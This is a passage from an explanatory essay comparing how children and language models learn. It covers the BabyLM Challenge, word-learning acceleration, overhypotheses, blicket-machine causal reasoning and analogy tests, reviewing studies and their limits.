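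Later evidence is mixed. Alan Kersten and Julie Earles (2001) found that adults learned a miniature language better when they heard small pieces of it before whole sentences. This supports starting with simple input, but the study did not reduce the adults' memory capacity. Joshua Hartshorne, Joshua Tenenbaum and Steven Pinker (2018) analysed an online grammar quiz taken by about 670,000 people. They estimated that the ability to learn grammar hardly falls until about age 17, although memory improves greatly throughout childhood. If a small memory were children's main advantage, this ability should fall much earlier. Frans van der Slik and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data and found a steady decline in some groups of learners, so the estimate of 17 is uncertain.

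Training language models on easy text first has brought little benefit in contests that limit them to child-sized amounts of data. Masato Mita, Ryo Yoshida and Yohei Oseki (2025) had more success with Elman's other method. They restricted how much preceding text small transformers could effectively use, then relaxed the limit during training. These models did better on grammar tests than models trained without the limit. The hypothesis therefore remains plausible for grammar, but nobody has shown that it explains a data gap of a thousandfold or more.

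"Less is more" does not directly contradict the argument from brain size, because it concerns working memory and not the number of synapses. Children have more synapses than adults because the brain prunes many of them as it matures. A child could therefore benefit from a small working memory and a very large network at the same time.

### What a synapse is worth

Nobody knows how many parameters equal one synapse. David Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed model of one brain cell. This suggests that counting each synapse as one parameter underestimates the brain's capacity. But they didn't test how many brain cells it would take to imitate an artificial network, and some of the cell's complicated behaviour may contribute nothing to thought.

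Other facts make the brain look wasteful. By a simple count, GPT-3 was almost a thousand times smaller than a brain, and far smaller if each synapse is worth many parameters. Yet Branwen doubts that GPT-3 had less than a hundred-thousandth of a brain's knowledge or ability. He finds a thousandth more plausible, which would mean that the brain gets much less from each parameter's worth of capacity. Some children who lose half their brain early in life still develop fairly well. Brain volume is only weakly related to intelligence among people, and chimpanzees, whose brains are less than a third the size of ours, often seem competitive with some people at solving problems. If the number of connections were the main source of efficient learning, one would expect these differences to matter more.

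Intelligent animals such as primates, whales and elephants tend to grow up slowly, which is a puzzle for the argument that greater capacity can close the gap. Larger models improve more with each token, so an animal with a large brain should need less experience to become competent. These animals may have more to learn, but size alone would not predict their long childhoods.

The Chinchilla calculation puts an upper bound on how much a larger network would help, even though we don't know how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to. If the parameter count N goes to infinity, the data needed to match a compute-optimal model's loss falls only about sevenfold. This assumes that the larger network has the same scaling exponents as today's transformers, and no one has measured a brain's exponents. If they are better, the brain's advantage comes from how it learns or what it learns from, as well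 as from its size.

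## Models trained on the language a child hears

The Chinchilla law comes from models trained on billions of tokens, so it is a poor guide to what a model could learn from the amount of language a child hears. Researchers can find out by training a model on that amount and testing it. Wilcox and colleagues argue that only such models can settle much about how children learn grammar. A network trained on trillions of words may pick up a rule from evidence that no child gets. If a network with no built-in grammar learns the rule from 100 million words, a child could in principle learn it the same way, although this wouldn't prove that children do.

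### The BabyLM Challenge

Wilcox and several co-authors run the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023. Its main division allows 100 million words of training text, about the most an American child has heard by adolescence. A smaller division allows 10 million, the number a child hears by about 18 months at Frank's middle rate.

Entrants may choose their own text, but the organisers also supply a corpus. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has 29 million words of talk with young children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from an encyclopedia in simple English. Most of the rest is conversation between adults.

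At first the rules limited the amount of text but not how often a model could go through it. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, made more than 450 passes over the larger corpus of 100 million words, processing about 45 billion words in total, and more than 2,000 passes over the smaller one. Wilcox and colleagues later trained the same design with only 20 passes, and its scores fell slightly, to the level of the other leading systems. Since 2025 the limit has been ten passes, partly because children don't hear the same sentences hundreds of times.

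The main grammar test is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is correct and the other contains a small mistake, as in "The keys to the drawer are rusty" and "The keys to the drawer is rusty". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Other tests, from the GLUE and SuperGLUE collections, cover tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For these, each model in the contest is fine-tuned on labelled examples.

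| Model in the 2023 contest | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE and SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 10 million words | 63 | 62 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80 | 74 |
| Best baseline | 100 million words | 75 | 70 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85 | 78 |
| RoBERTa | about 30 billion words | 87 | 79 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | about 2 trillion tokens | 84 | 84 |

For the second group of tests, Llama 2 was given examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned, so its score of 84 isn't strictly comparable with the scores above it. On BLiMP, individual people score about 90%, and their majority answer scores 96%.

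On this measure of grammar, a small network trained on about as many words as a child hears did as well as one trained on roughly 20,000 times more text. This counts against the view that a standard network needs vast amounts of data, or a child's special ways of learning, to pick up most of English grammar. It also gives little support to the capacity thesis, because many of the contest's networks have only about 100 million parameters. But Llama 2 had clearly learned a great deal that BLiMP doesn't measure. In 2025 the contest's models still scored below both people and a 70-billion-parameter Llama on the GLUE tasks.

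Most of the leading systems are also masked models, which learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas a listener hears a sentence in order. The best model that only predicts the next word, a GPT-2 trained on 100 million words, scores 75 on BLiMP. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, trains on both tasks and scores 86. No new system beat it in the main division in 2025.

Wilcox and colleagues find it hard to draw lessons about children from the changes that made these systems work, since most of those changes only make a network easier to train. One possible exception is representing a word's position separately from its meaning, which might make it easier to learn abstract roles such as "subject". Another successful entry cut up the training text and recombined each piece 40 times. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, written by an entrant, lists recombination among the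 methods that can make up for a small dataset. Recombination may teach a network which groups of words belong together, though no child hears language in this form.

### Easier text, pictures and conversation

Many entrants have tried to copy some aspect of childhood. The most popular idea is to train on simple text before difficult text, despite the poor results mentioned earlier. One team in 2023 varied the vocabulary, the measure of difficulty and the training task, and none of its orderings improved results across the tests.

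In some 2025 experiments with artificially simplified text, models with fewer than 200 million parameters benefited from training on the simple version first, while larger ones did better with simple and original text mixed together. Using the model's own errors or uncertainty to select the next training examples worked better than an order chosen by people. The benefit seemed to come from grouping similar examples, whether they ran from easy to hard or hard to easy. Selecting examples based on the model's errors or uncertainty somewhat resembles a child choosing what to look at, but the researchers chose the selection rule and the model didn't seek out examples itself.

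Adding pictures has helped even less. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) introduced a corpus that pairs text with images, but no entry that year beat the organisers' picture-trained models, and neither did the only picture-trained entry in 2025. The organisers' models averaged about 55 on the language tests, roughly the same as a GPT-2 trained on text alone and well below GPT-BERT's 63. This was a limited test of what sight contributes, because half the words in the picture corpus are captions and entrants received the images already processed by another network.

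In 2025 the contest let models learn from a teacher, which was another language model. In the best of these entries, the learner continued a story and the teacher scored the result for coherence, readability and creativity. The learner averaged 54 on the language tests. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, report that no model with a teacher beat the best models trained only on text. The organisers have dropped the separate divisions for models that learn from teachers and models that learn from pictures.

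Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a 135-million-parameter model on 10 million words of real conversation between children and adults, three turns at a time. It scored 56% on the grammar benchmark BLiMP, compared with 72% for a baseline, but was better than the baseline at telling a child's real reply from a random one of the same length, 64% to 58%. Further training on pairs of real and random replies raised the reply score to 68% but did not improve its grammar.

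Padovani and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for replies that another language model rated highly or might have produced. None of these rewards meaningfully improved its grammar scores, and most made it worse at recognising the child's real reply.

The results show that a standard network doesn't become a much better learner when its text comes from a child's conversations. Conversation may still help children, because a transcript keeps only the words. When an adult says "Look, it's rolling!", the child can see the ball and usually knows what the adult is looking at. The results can't show whether the network lacks this kind of information or something about the way children learn.

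### Rules that children learn and models miss

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) argue in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that researchers have inferred too much from BabyLM. Their first objection is that the training text often resembles what a child hears in amount but not in kind. GPT-BERT's 2024 training text was one-third BabyLM corpus, one-third educational web pages and one-third Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style passages written by a larger language model. Only about 10% of it was speech to children. The 2025 winner in the smaller division used no speech to children.

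A second objection is that BLiMP mostly tests common patterns, while the debate over innate grammar concerns rarer ones. A classic example is turning a statement with two verbs into a question:

```
Statement:             The boy who is smiling is happy.
Correct question:      Is the boy who is smiling happy?
Wrong, linear rule:    Is the boy who smiling is happy?
```

The linear rule moves the first "is" in the sentence to the front. It works for "The boy is happy", and children mostly hear simple sentences like this. The correct rule moves the "is" that belongs to the main clause, so a learner needs some idea of the sentence's structure.

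In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of network on transcripts of speech to children and found that both leaned towards the linear rule. Children rarely follow that rule. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got three- to five-year-olds to ask such questions, and none made the linear mistake. Their usual mistake was to say the verb twice, as in "Is the boy who is smiling is happy?" Ben Ambridge and colleagues (2008) later heard an occasional linear error from a child. They also thought the doubled verbs might come from common word sequences in what children hear, so the difference between children and networks may be less absolute than it first appeared.

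A newer test, PoSH-Bench, collects pairs of sentences of this kind. A GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% overall and barely above chance on forming questions. Training on more of the same kind of text, up to 50 million words, didn't improve the results on questions.

Wilcox and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion from the 2023 contest. They looked separately at the parts of BLiMP relevant to the innateness debate, including some about questions, and found that the entries did no worse on them than on the rest. The two results come from different networks tested on different sentences. A GPT-2 trained on 100 million words scores 11 points below GPT-BERT on BLiMP, so its trouble with questions may partly reflect a weaker design.

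Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models have not refuted the case for innate grammar, and add that the models' failures don't prove it either. This seems right, because a failure shows only that one kind of network, trained on one kind of text, didn't find the rule. A success would be more informative, because a single working example would show that a rule can be learned without built-in grammar.

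Bazin and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that a faithful model of a child should be sensitive to the difference between Wikipedia and speech to children, whereas small models learn about as much grammar from both. We don't know how sensitive a child would be, because no child has learned language only from encyclopedia articles. Both sources contain a lot of ordinary English grammar, and a good learner might get it from either.

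Models also differ from children in how they learn words. Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen (2022) compared the order in which children and several language models learn more than 600 words. The models depended much more on how often a word occurs than the children did, and a word's length and the concreteness of its meaning had quite different effects in the two groups. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists a comparison of this kind among the contest's 2026 tests, along with one between models' predictions and people's reading times.

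In 2025 the contest also tested models on the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed". Children of four or five can put regular endings on invented words, and often go through a stage of saying "goed" for "went". The models made no progress over the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to improve. Charpentier and colleagues wonder whether this marks a change from memorising to generalising. But the test compares models' answers with adults' preferences, so a model would lose marks for making a four-year-old's mistakes.

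### Transcripts and video from individual children

Unlike the BabyLM corpus, which mixes material from many sources, the language a child learns from comes from the people at home. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) used recordings from cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking families. They trained a separate model on each family's transcripts, then others on mixtures of transcripts and on all the transcripts together. The family with the most data supplied about 725,000 tokens, not much more than a child hears in a month, and all 20 families supplied 2.8 million.

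The table gives the results for GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The first, third and fourth tests offer two choices, so chance is 50%. The score on the second is a correlation with people's ratings of how similar two words are, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Test | Average for one family | All 20 families |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, with simple vocabulary | 55.2% | 67.1% |
| Similarity of word meanings | 0.05 | 0.15 |
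| Properties of new kinds of thing | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Everyday knowledge | 50.2% | 50.1% |

Models trained on more transcripts got better at grammar and slightly better at word meanings, but showed no measurable gain in knowledge of the world. With all the families' data, models with three to four times as many parameters scored only 3 to 4 points higher on grammar and no better on everyday knowledge. A toddler who has heard this much talk knows that cups fall and dogs bark, but at this scale the talk alone doesn't seem to contain enough for a standard network to learn such facts.

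Feng and colleagues got steadier progress on all four tests with up to 200 million tokens of conversations between adults and children, written by GPT-4. These covered a wider range of situations than the recordings, and that variety plausibly made the difference. The models may also have learned some of GPT-4's knowledge from the conversations in an easily learned form, which no child gets from a parent.

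Models trained on talk from two families could score several points apart even when the amounts of talk were similar. The researchers searched 175 features of the transcripts for the cause, and the best predictors included variety in grammatical patterns and how strongly one word predicts the next. With only 25 sets of training data to compare, some of these features probably stood out by chance. The models' predictions were also of little use for estimating when children would learn particular words, and counting how often a word occurs worked better.

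In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on something closer to a child's experience. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that an Australian boy wore on his head from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The footage covered about 1% of his waking life. The network received still images paired with transcripts of what someone was saying at that moment, and learned to give matching images and words similar representations. It had no special rules about what words can mean.

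The researchers then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four images from the boy's recordings. Across 22 words, it chose the right image 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they scrambled the pairing of images and speech before training, the score fell almost to chance. On photographs of unfamiliar objects against a plain background, the network scored about 35%, still above chance.

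So simple association can solve part of Quine's "gavagai" problem with very little data, at least for names of common objects. Sight was useful here, although it didn't help in BabyLM, which tested different things. An image can show what "ball" refers to, but it contains little that would help with verb agreement.

The boy's curiosity and his parents' attention also helped the network. He turned his head towards interesting things and his parents talked about what he was doing, so the network didn't have to explore or attract an adult's attention itself.

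### Why children's word learning speeds up

A three-year-old learns words far more easily than a one-year-old. In the study that supplied the speech counts used earlier, Frank asked whether this is only because experience accumulates, or because an older child learns more from each new hour of speech. In the first case, each word is like a bucket that gains a drop every time the child hears it, and the child starts to say the word when the bucket is full. Many buckets may fill at around the same age, so vocabulary can grow quickly even if the drops stay the same size. In the second case, the drops get bigger as the child gets older.

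His model gives the probability P that a child says a particular word:

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

θ = ξ + κ × ln(t/18) + ln H

- θ is the child's ability at age t, in months.
- δ is the difficulty of the word.
- ξ is how efficiently the child learns at 18 months.
- κ is the acceleration exponent.
- H is the number of waking hours in a month, about 365.

If κ is 1, the drops stay the same size. If it is more than 1, they grow.

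If a child has a 10% chance of saying a word at 18 months, the odds are 1 to 9. By 24 months the child is a third older, and the formula multiplies the odds by (24/18)^κ. If κ is 1, the odds rise by a third and the chance becomes 13%. If κ is 11.5, the odds rise about 27-fold and the chance becomes 75%. In terms of drops, an hour of talk at 24 months then adds about 20 times as much as an hour at 18 months.

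Frank fitted the formula to parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. Each child's parents had filled in, at least three times, a checklist of the words their child said. Across the five sets of reports, κ was between 10.6 and 13.3, and the fitted model estimated that κ was above 1 for 99.5% of children. Without acceleration, the formula fitted far worse and implied that children would learn the words on the checklist at ages from 5 months to 21 years, although toddlers were already saying them.

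An increase in adult talk doesn't explain the result, because in recordings from four other studies, the number of words adults said per hour hardly changed as children grew. Among 371 Norwegian children with many checklists, accounting for acceleration also improved the model's forecast of the next checklist for 92% of them when it had five earlier ones.

Frank trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on up to 24 million words from transcripts of children's conversations, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. He tracked how well the models predicted each of 609 checklist words, first during training and then across 180 models trained on different amounts of text. The equivalent exponent was about 1 in both analyses. When he applied the same word-by-word method to children, their exponents were still around 8 or more.

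The models' loss followed a scaling law of the usual kind:

loss = 2.94 + 312/D^0.32

Each doubling of the number of words in the training data removed about a fifth of the loss that more data could still remove, and this fraction was the same at every size. In children, the corresponding fraction rose with experience.

Frank describes the result as a statistical fit, not a causal test, because he did not change how the children learned. He also relied on parents' reports, which partly reflect how well a child can speak.

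The two exponents also come from different measurements. Parents mark on a checklist whether a child says a word, while a model's predictions improve gradually. If children start saying a word once their knowledge of it passes some threshold, gradual learning could look sudden on a checklist, which might exaggerate the contrast between children and models. Such a threshold would not so easily explain why words learned later seem to need fewer hearings.

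If the acceleration is real, its cause matters for the dispute over size. Frank suggests that children's memory and processing speed improve during these years, and that children also learn to learn, using words and grammar they already know to make sense of new ones. The first explanation is partly about capacity, and a GPT-2 can't mature in this way because its number of parameters stays fixed during training. The second is what Brown and colleagues meant by meta-learning, and Smith's experiments with the shape bias show one way a child might do it. Frank used only one size of model, so his experiment can't show whether a larger model's learning would begin to accelerate.

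### In-context learning from a small corpus

In-context learning was also supposed to provide learning to learn. In 2025 the BabyLM organisers tried replacing fine-tuning with prompts, but gave up because models trained on so little text didn't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. Choshen and colleagues still listed this as an open problem in 2026.

Charpentier and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues, whose models developed induction heads only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The current rules allow ten passes over 100 million words, which is a billion words and probably less than two billion tokens, so training stops before that point. At Frank's middle rate, a 12-year-old would be even further from it, yet a child can guess the meaning of a new word at age three.

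There are faint signs that these models can use what came earlier in a text. In one BabyLM test, a passage describes people putting things into numbered boxes and taking them out, and the model has to choose the right contents from five options. Padovani's dialogue model scored 31%, where guessing would score 20%. But the test of new kinds of thing in the table above is closer to what a child does with an unfamiliar word. The model reads that an invented creature is a kind of familiar animal and has to infer that it shares that animal's properties. The models trained on families' transcripts scored at chance, and the dialogue model scored 52%.

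The shortage of words can't be the whole explanation. The models in Chan's experiments with handwritten characters, and the tiny transformers that Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield compared with people, learned to use examples without large amounts of text. They were trained on data in which looking back at earlier input helped them find the answer. Looking back helps less consistently in ordinary text, and a small model may gain more at first from learning which words are common and which usually follow each other.

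Wentao Wang and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*. They collected sentences that used the same word, replaced the word with a placeholder symbol, and trained a network to produce another sentence that used the symbol correctly. This gave the network repeated practice at inferring a word's use from a few examples. A network trained from scratch on about as much child-directed speech as a child hears became about as good at this task as a large language model pretrained on far more text.

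This is the best evidence that fast word learning doesn't require an enormous corpus or network. It does seem to require training that rewards fast learning. GPT-3 got this training by accident from the varied text of a large part of the web, while Wang and colleagues provided it deliberately. A child may get some of it from ordinary conversation, because a parent who mentions an ibex at the zoo will probably mention it several more times before the family moves on.

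## Whether models acquire children's ways of learning

The fourth premise of the developmental argument is that training a model to predict text doesn't supply the means by which children learn, so the argument holds only if results like that of Wang and colleagues are exceptions. If programmers build those means into a model, as the MIT group did with knowledge of other agents' goals, the argument is unaffected, since its supporters recommend such additions. If training produces them, that counts against the argument, and it also supports the capacity thesis if they appear because the model is larger.

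### One name for each thing

A child who hears "quokka" and picks the unfamiliar animal is relying on mutual exclusivity, the assumption that each kind of thing has only one name. Kanishk Gandhi and Brenden Lake reported in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks* (2020) that standard networks tend to attach a new word to something familiar. During training, the right answer is always one the network has already seen, so training doesn't reward keeping an unused answer for a new word.

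Whether a model shows the bias depends on its training. *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* (2025) cites a 2024 study that did find the child's bias in networks that learned from images and spoken words. It also cites evidence that the bias develops differently in children who grow up with several languages, so in children too it seems to depend partly on experience.

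*MEBench* (Thai, Stojanov and colleagues, 2025) tested large models that take both images and text. Each model saw a scene of familiar and unfamiliar objects and was asked, for example, "Where is the 'dax'?" The models had only a weak preference for the unfamiliar object. When there were several unfamiliar objects, a clue about their positions helped somewhat. The models date from early 2025 at the latest, so the result shows that a great deal of training had not produced a strong preference by then. It does not show whether newer models have one.

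### Generalisations about categories

The shape bias that Smith and colleagues taught to toddlers is an example of an overhypothesis, a generalisation about how categories are organised. The philosopher Nelson Goodman explained the idea with bags of marbles. Suppose you have opened several bags and found only blue marbles in one, only red in another, and so on. If you then draw one green marble from a new bag, you will expect the rest to be green, because you have learned that marbles in the same bag tend to be the same colour.

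Charles Kemp and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2007. For names and shapes, it comes to

P(the next thing with this name has shape s) = (nₛ + α × βₛ) ÷ (n + α)

- n is the number of things with this name that the learner has seen.
- nₛ is how many of them had shape s.
- βₛ is how common shape s is among all things.
- α is how mixed categories usually are, which the learner estimates from the categories it already knows.

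Suppose there are ten equally common shapes and the learner has seen one example of a new name. The probability that the next thing with that name has the same shape is more than 99% if α is 0.005, but only 61% if α is 0.78. A learner with the right overhypothesis can therefore learn a category's shape from one example.

Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, tested whether small transformers acquire this kind of knowledge by predicting text. The training sentences used invented words, as in "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where "mundi" is a shape, "zeppo" a colour and "frell" a texture. Every blicket was mundi, but colour and texture varied from one blicket to another. There were 32 such kinds, with 12 to 16 examples of each. An ideal learner would have estimated α at 0.005 from this text, and at 0.78 from a version in which the reliable feature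 differed from kind to kind.

Cacioli trained networks with 3.4 million, 10 million and 25.6 million parameters on eight versions of the text, for a total of 120 runs. The networks always ranked the right shape above a wrong one when the question used a noun from training, but they scored only 50 to 52% on new nouns, where guessing would score 50%. Cacioli concluded that predicting the next token, at least under these conditions, produces memory for examples without the overhypothesis.

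The main test can't support that conclusion, because it included no example of the new noun before the question about its shape. When n is 0, the formula reduces to βₛ, which is one in ten for every shape, so even the ideal learner would have to guess, as would a child who had never seen a "zull".

A smaller, fairer test had the network read "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing" and then predict the shape of a zull. The right shape's average rank among the network's predictions improved from 5.65 to 4.28, but it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The network had become more likely to repeat a word it had just read, without connecting that word to zulls.

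This is a real failure, but it may have a mundane cause. Training had never adjusted the network's representations of the new nouns, so the network could hardly tell them apart. A large model usually avoids this problem by splitting an invented word into tokens that were common in its training data. Cacioli also points out that the repetitive sentences may have encouraged shortcuts. In one version of the text, some kinds had a reliable texture instead of a reliable shape. The networks got 98 to 100% of these right when given the usual sentence pattern, but 14 to 24% when given only the noun.

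Networks of all three sizes did equally badly, which Cacioli takes as a sign that larger ones would fail too. That is a long extrapolation from a network nearly 7,000 times smaller than GPT-3. The lack of variety seems a more likely obstacle, since the transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained needed thousands of different tasks before they generalised. If so, the child's advantage is needing much less variety, as with Smith's toddlers, who learned four names.

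### The blicket machine

The blicket machine that Lucas and colleagues used can follow two kinds of rule. Under a disjunctive (OR) rule, any one of the objects called blickets sets it off. Under a conjunctive (AND) rule, all the blickets have to be on the machine together. Preschoolers accepted the AND rule more readily than students did.

With N objects, there are 2^N possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, which makes 2^(N+1) hypotheses, or 32 for four objects. Researchers measure how useful a test is by how many hypotheses it rules out:

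information gained, in bits = log₂(hypotheses before the test ÷ hypotheses after it)

A test that halves the list gains one bit of information, so a learner who always halved it would need five tests. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) describes a virtual machine on which people and programs can do exactly the same task by adding objects, removing them and pressing a "check" button.

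In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik describe giving several early language models, including versions of GPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA, written records of what children had seen. A record might state that the blue and red objects together had lit up the machine, and the model had to decide whether the red one was a blicket. Children had worked out the rule from a handful of observations, some from their own experiments, but the models struggled. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) likewise found LaMDA largely unable to keep track of the evidence. It suggested that this kind of learning may require exploring the real world, and that language alone is not enough.

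In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) let newer models choose their own tests in a text game with four or eight objects. The models usually solved the OR rule but did much worse on the AND rule. A program that always chose the most informative test solved both every time, so the AND rule isn't harder in principle. The models improved when given that program's observations, but most still made mistakes.

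The researchers also repeated the demonstrations that Lucas and others had used with people. Even when the evidence pointed to AND, most of the models leaned towards OR, as adults did and four-year-olds did not. This bias appeared in models of different sizes. The result complicates the developmental argument, because adults presumably still have most of a child's ways of learning. A model that fails as adults do may therefore have the wrong expectations rather than lack those ways of learning.

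A simple remedy supports this reading. GX-Chen and colleagues had the model list possible rules, treat them all as equally probable, and choose tests that would eliminate as many as possible. This greatly reduced the bias without changing the model's weights. Lucas had similarly attributed the difference between children and students to how firmly they held their starting assumptions.

GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that models absorb the bias from text written by adults. That can't be the whole explanation, because models don't copy every adult error. For example, rain or a sprinkler can make a lawn wet, so if we see a wet lawn and learn that it rained, we should think it less likely that the sprinkler was on. People adjust too little in such cases, but *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that most models adjust strongly, as they should.

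The most recent comparison shows a large improvement. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik, tested six models and 102 adults on a four-object machine. The learners could run any tests they liked and had to identify both the right objects and the rule.

| Learner | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
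| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. In the AND trials it solved, it used 10.4 tests on average, while adults who succeeded used 11.2. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally fell short of the "top" human explorers on the AND rule, but they chose those people for having perfect answers, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5.

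Adults also looked better in this experiment than they did in 2014. Under the AND rule, adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects 69% of the time, compared with 45% for those who only watched someone else's tests. The preschoolers' advantage may therefore be largest when people learn from someone else's demonstrations. Samiei and colleagues tested no children, so nobody knows whether four-year-olds would keep their lead in this version, or how they would compare with GPT-5.

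A more demanding task changes the rule halfway through. In Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did such tasks with and without extra structure, which included a plan for exploring and a second model that monitored progress. If a reliable rule seemed to have stopped working, the system told Sonnet that the rule appeared to have changed and that it should look for the new one. The additions improved accuracy, and the plan accounted for 94% of the gain. They did not reliably help when the order of the objects mattered or when the machine worked only some of the time.

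This is a fairly blatant built-in mechanism, since the message contains the idea that Sonnet was supposed to come up with. It shows that the idea is useful. Alderete and colleagues go further, claiming that no AI system tested so far can revise the kinds of hypothesis it considers. GPT-6 Astra's later scores on ARC-AGI-3 make this claim hard to defend, because the standard harness didn't explain the games' rules or goals.

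### Looking for evidence against a guess

Children and scientists both need to test their guesses, but people often look for evidence that they are right. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason gave 29 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" may try 8, 10, 12, which fits. The actual rule was any three increasing numbers. Trying 1, 2, 3, which breaks the suspected rule, would have helped to reveal this. Six people were right the first time they announced a rule, and 21 had found it by the end.

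In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models or versions of models similar problems with various hidden rules. Their results for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 separate the effects of size and method unusually well. With reasoning switched on, the versions with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters found the rule 21%, 34% and 41% of the time. But the larger versions were no more inclined to run tests that contradicted their guesses. All three ran at least five tests that agreed with the current guess for every one that contradicted it.

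The researchers then told the models to take a property of their last set of numbers and try the opposite. The 32-billion-parameter version ran one test that contradicted its guess for every two that agreed with it, and its success rose to 61%. Across the six reasoning models, this instruction and a similar one raised the average from 42% to 56%. Confirming tests can help by exposing a guess that is too broad, but most of the hidden rules here were broader than the obvious guess.

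Finally, Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of this behaviour. The models then did it without the instruction. They also improved on the blicket task, which the fine-tuning did not cover, and at correcting their own mistakes in mathematics. In these experiments, a larger model got better results with much the same habits, whereas training changed the habits.

### Analogies in pictures and letters

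If a toy doubles in size in one picture, a three-year-old can usually predict what the same change would do to another toy. *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) tests this ability with everyday objects. In each question, an object changes in colour, size, number or direction, or is mirrored. The learner first identifies what kind of thing changed, then specifies how it changed, and finally picks the picture that shows the same change in a new object. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time on the first step and a third of the time on the other two.

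The study compared the models with 42 children aged three to five, who did ten problems each, and 250 adults. OpenAI's o1, the best model, did well on colour and size but worse than the children on number and reflection. Models usually did worse at each successive step. They often identified the type of change but failed to apply it. On their weak categories, they failed even when the researchers told them the correct rule. These failures suggest that the models have more trouble handling images than learning a rule from one example.

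Later scores vary widely. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports results on 700 of the problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash got all three steps right on 76.0% of them, GPT-4o on 35.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30.7%. When a separate program supplied hints about the patterns, Sonnet's score rose to 51.0%, while Gemini's rose by only three points. The problems are public, so some of the models may have trained on them.

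Children learn to make these comparisons without special training, but a neural network can learn to make them too if someone trains it for the purpose. In jsalvasoler (2025), *A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA-ICCV Challenge*, a system designed for a contest on these problems scored 95.9% and took second place.

*BabyVision* (2026) tested more basic visual skills with 388 problems that depend as little as possible on language. The best model, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that three-year-olds score about 40% and six-year-olds about 65%. It also reports scores of 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude 4.5 Opus. These models score far closer together on most tests of reasoning, so the gap here probably reflects how their developers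 trained them on images. The figures date from January 2026, and newer models may do much better.

Text puzzles avoid the problem with vision. In the University of Amsterdam's *An 8 year old defeats AI* (2025), children aged seven to nine, adults and four AI models completed patterns of letters. If "ab" changes to "ac", for example, "gh" should change to "gi". They then did the same in the Greek alphabet and in an alphabet of arbitrary symbols. The children scored 67% and the models 34%. The children and adults carried the rule over to the new alphabets easily, but the models did not.

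Ordinary word analogies give the opposite result. *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (2025) compared eight models with 14,006 Dutch children aged 7 to 12 on problems from an online learning programme. All the models did at least as well as the children. They succeeded partly by picking a word that often goes with the others, as young children do. In these two studies, the children outperformed the models on new material but not on familiar material.

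### Imitation and innovation

Gopnik explains results like these by describing a language model as a way of passing on what people already know, like writing or a library. In her view, it can summarise and recombine an enormous amount of human knowledge, but children can find out things that nobody has told them. She and her co-authors chose the blicket machine because it is a new device with a new name, so the answer can't be learned from culture. In July 2026 she was still arguing, in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, that children have abilities AI lacks.

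The explanation fitted the models of 2023 well, but by the same test it does not fit GPT-5, which worked out the rules of an invented machine more often than adults did.

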